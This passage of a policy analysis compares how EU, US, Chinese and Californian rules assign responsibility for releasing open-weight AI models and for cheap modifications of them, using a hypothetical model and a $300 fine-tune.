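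In principle, a cheap modification that makes a model much more dangerous could still make the modifier a provider, because the guidelines aren't binding and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the European Commission's *General FAQ* says that modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, which it equates with meeting the one-third threshold. A hobbyist who spends $300 on a modification therefore has little reason to expect any duties under the Act.

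The original developer has to consider such modifications instead. Under the code, the developer's tests must match the skills of likely misusers, and its safeguards must be robust enough against attacks such as fine-tuning, given how it plans to release the model. This division fits the Commission's reason for the threshold, which is that it considers the effects of larger modifications too hard for the original developer to foresee. For inexpensive changes, the result is close to the boundary that works best for Stable Diffusion, which includes foreseeable, inexpensive modified versions.

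The rules leave a gap for mid-sized modifications. Suppose a biology start-up like the one in METR's example spends $20 million retraining the invented model before publishing its version. The start-up has used 2 × 10²⁵ operations, a fifth of the Commission's threshold, so it probably isn't a provider. The original developer could hardly have predicted what the start-up would do. Neither party clearly has to assess the new model's risk.

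The answer could change if the original developer kept its computing figures secret. When a modifier can't find out or estimate how much computing went into the original model, the threshold for a model with systemic risk becomes a third of 10²⁵ operations, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴. The start-up would then be well over the threshold, although its model would be no more dangerous.

### The United States: from monitoring to voluntary review

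The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Commerce Department, studied open-weight models in 2024 on President Biden's instructions. NTIA (2024) advised the government to monitor these models but not to restrict the ones available at the time.

NTIA's *Background* chapter counted a risk from open weights as marginal only if it was greater than the risk from similar closed models, from other technology such as search engines or smaller AI models, and from open models already released. Suppose that, on some scale, a new open model poses a risk of 10, closed models 7, search engines 2 and existing open models 9. The new model's marginal risk is then 1, because it is measured against the riskiest alternative.

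This was a sensible way to decide whether to restrict future releases, since restrictions can't recall weights that are already public. NTIA also warned that releasing an unsafe system isn't wise just because equally unsafe ones exist. But under its definition, such a release has no marginal risk, so anyone who wants to act on the warning needs a different measure.

Evidence that a release was dangerous might also come only after the release, because researchers mostly study models that are already public. NTIA's *Risks and Benefits of Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* called marginal risks extremely difficult to quantify. It also acknowledged a gap in its scope, because the order that commissioned it covered only models with at least tens of billions of parameters. Many image generators are smaller.

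NTIA's *Recommendations* proposed choosing warning signs for each risk, setting a threshold for each sign and preparing responses in advance. The government would also track the "policymaking runway", the time between a closed model gaining an ability and an open model matching it. In 2024, one estimate from commenters was about 18 months, and another was six months to a year. By July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute put the gap at four to seven months for hacking, which leaves little time to write a rule.

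The Trump administration revoked Biden's AI order on its first day. According to Lewis Brisbois' *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework for AI Oversight and Cybersecurity*, it issued its own order on 2 June 2026, after a new generation of models appeared. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* explains that officials would use classified tests of hacking ability to decide which models to cover. Developers could then give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to trusted partners. The order rules out using this process to create a compulsory licence.

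Forlini (2026) reported that in August the White House showed companies a draft of the review framework, which it had no plans to publish. *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (Mitchell, 2026) reported that the draft exempted open-weight models but that officials were considering including them. According to TechCentral.ie, the exemption was probably meant to keep the United States competitive with China. It is hard to justify on grounds of risk, because nobody can withdraw open-weight models after a mistake.

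The government had already used compulsion against closed models. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) describes a Commerce Department directive of 12 June that required Anthropic to get a licence before exporting Claude Mythos 5 or Fable 5 to any foreign person, even one inside the United States. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality, so it disabled both models worldwide.

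By mid-October, the US government had not put Chinese open-weight developers on the Entity List, its export blacklist, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (CTB with Zhou Zhou, 2026).

### China: technology that is already public

On 16 October 2026 China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (October 2026) reports that the draft exempts technology already public through open-source releases or papers, and would give other open-source exports a simpler licensing process. The draft covers deploying restricted models overseas but not using them through a website or app. The commerce ministry said one aim was to prevent misuse.

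Every publication adds to what is exempt, so the baseline moves. But the exemption applies to technology that is itself public, and a new model isn't public merely because an older one has the same abilities. The law could therefore treat two models with identical test scores differently if one relied on an unpublished method. This makes sense for protecting trade secrets but less for preventing misuse, because a criminal cares what a model can do, not how its developer built it.

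### One model under four sets of rules

Suppose a large company publishes the weights of the invented model above, which scores the same on every test as an open model that is already available. A month later, a hobbyist spends $300 on a modified version that coaches novices through making a biological weapon.

| Rules | Does the existing open model excuse the release? | Who answers for the modified version? |
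|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | No, because another foundation model isn't part of the baseline | The company, but mainly through duties to assess and disclose foreseeable risk |
| EU, AI Act and code | No, though some duties are lighter if the existing model qualifies as a safe reference | The company, for changes it should have foreseen. The hobbyist is probably not a provider |
| US, NTIA's analysis and the August 2026 draft | Yes under NTIA's definition, and the draft exempts open weights anyway | Nobody |
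| China, October 2026 draft | Not if the company's technology is new, though licensing would be simpler | Probably nobody, if the hobbyist is abroad |

The row for China assumes that the company is Chinese and that the model uses one of the listed technologies. The result for California depends on how much computation the company used to train the model. If it had used 9 × 10²⁵ operations instead of 3 × 10²⁶, SB 53 would not apply, even if the model were equally dangerous. The EU would still presume that the model poses systemic risk. California's Department of Technology has to recommend by 1 January 2027 whether to update SB 53's definition of the models it covers.

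If the hobbyist could have modified the older model just as easily, the release adds almost no risk, yet California and the EU still impose duties on the company. Those duties are reasonable because they mostly require testing and reporting. If each developer could skip its tests by pointing to an earlier model, all of them might rely on a model that nobody had tested. A ban would be much more burdensome and would prevent very little harm while the older model remained available, so NTIA had good reason to subtract the risk from existing models when it considered restrictions.

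SB 1047 would have gone further than SB 53 by forbidding the release if modified versions posed an unreasonable risk. The company could have argued that the older model would have enabled the same attack, but that argument would have been weak if the older model was also expensive enough for the bill to cover.

None of these rules places clear duties on the hobbyist. But the UK's ban on adapting a model to make child abuse images applies however little computing power the change takes. A similar offence for weapons would cover the $300 modification, though to enforce it the police would have to find the person who made the change.
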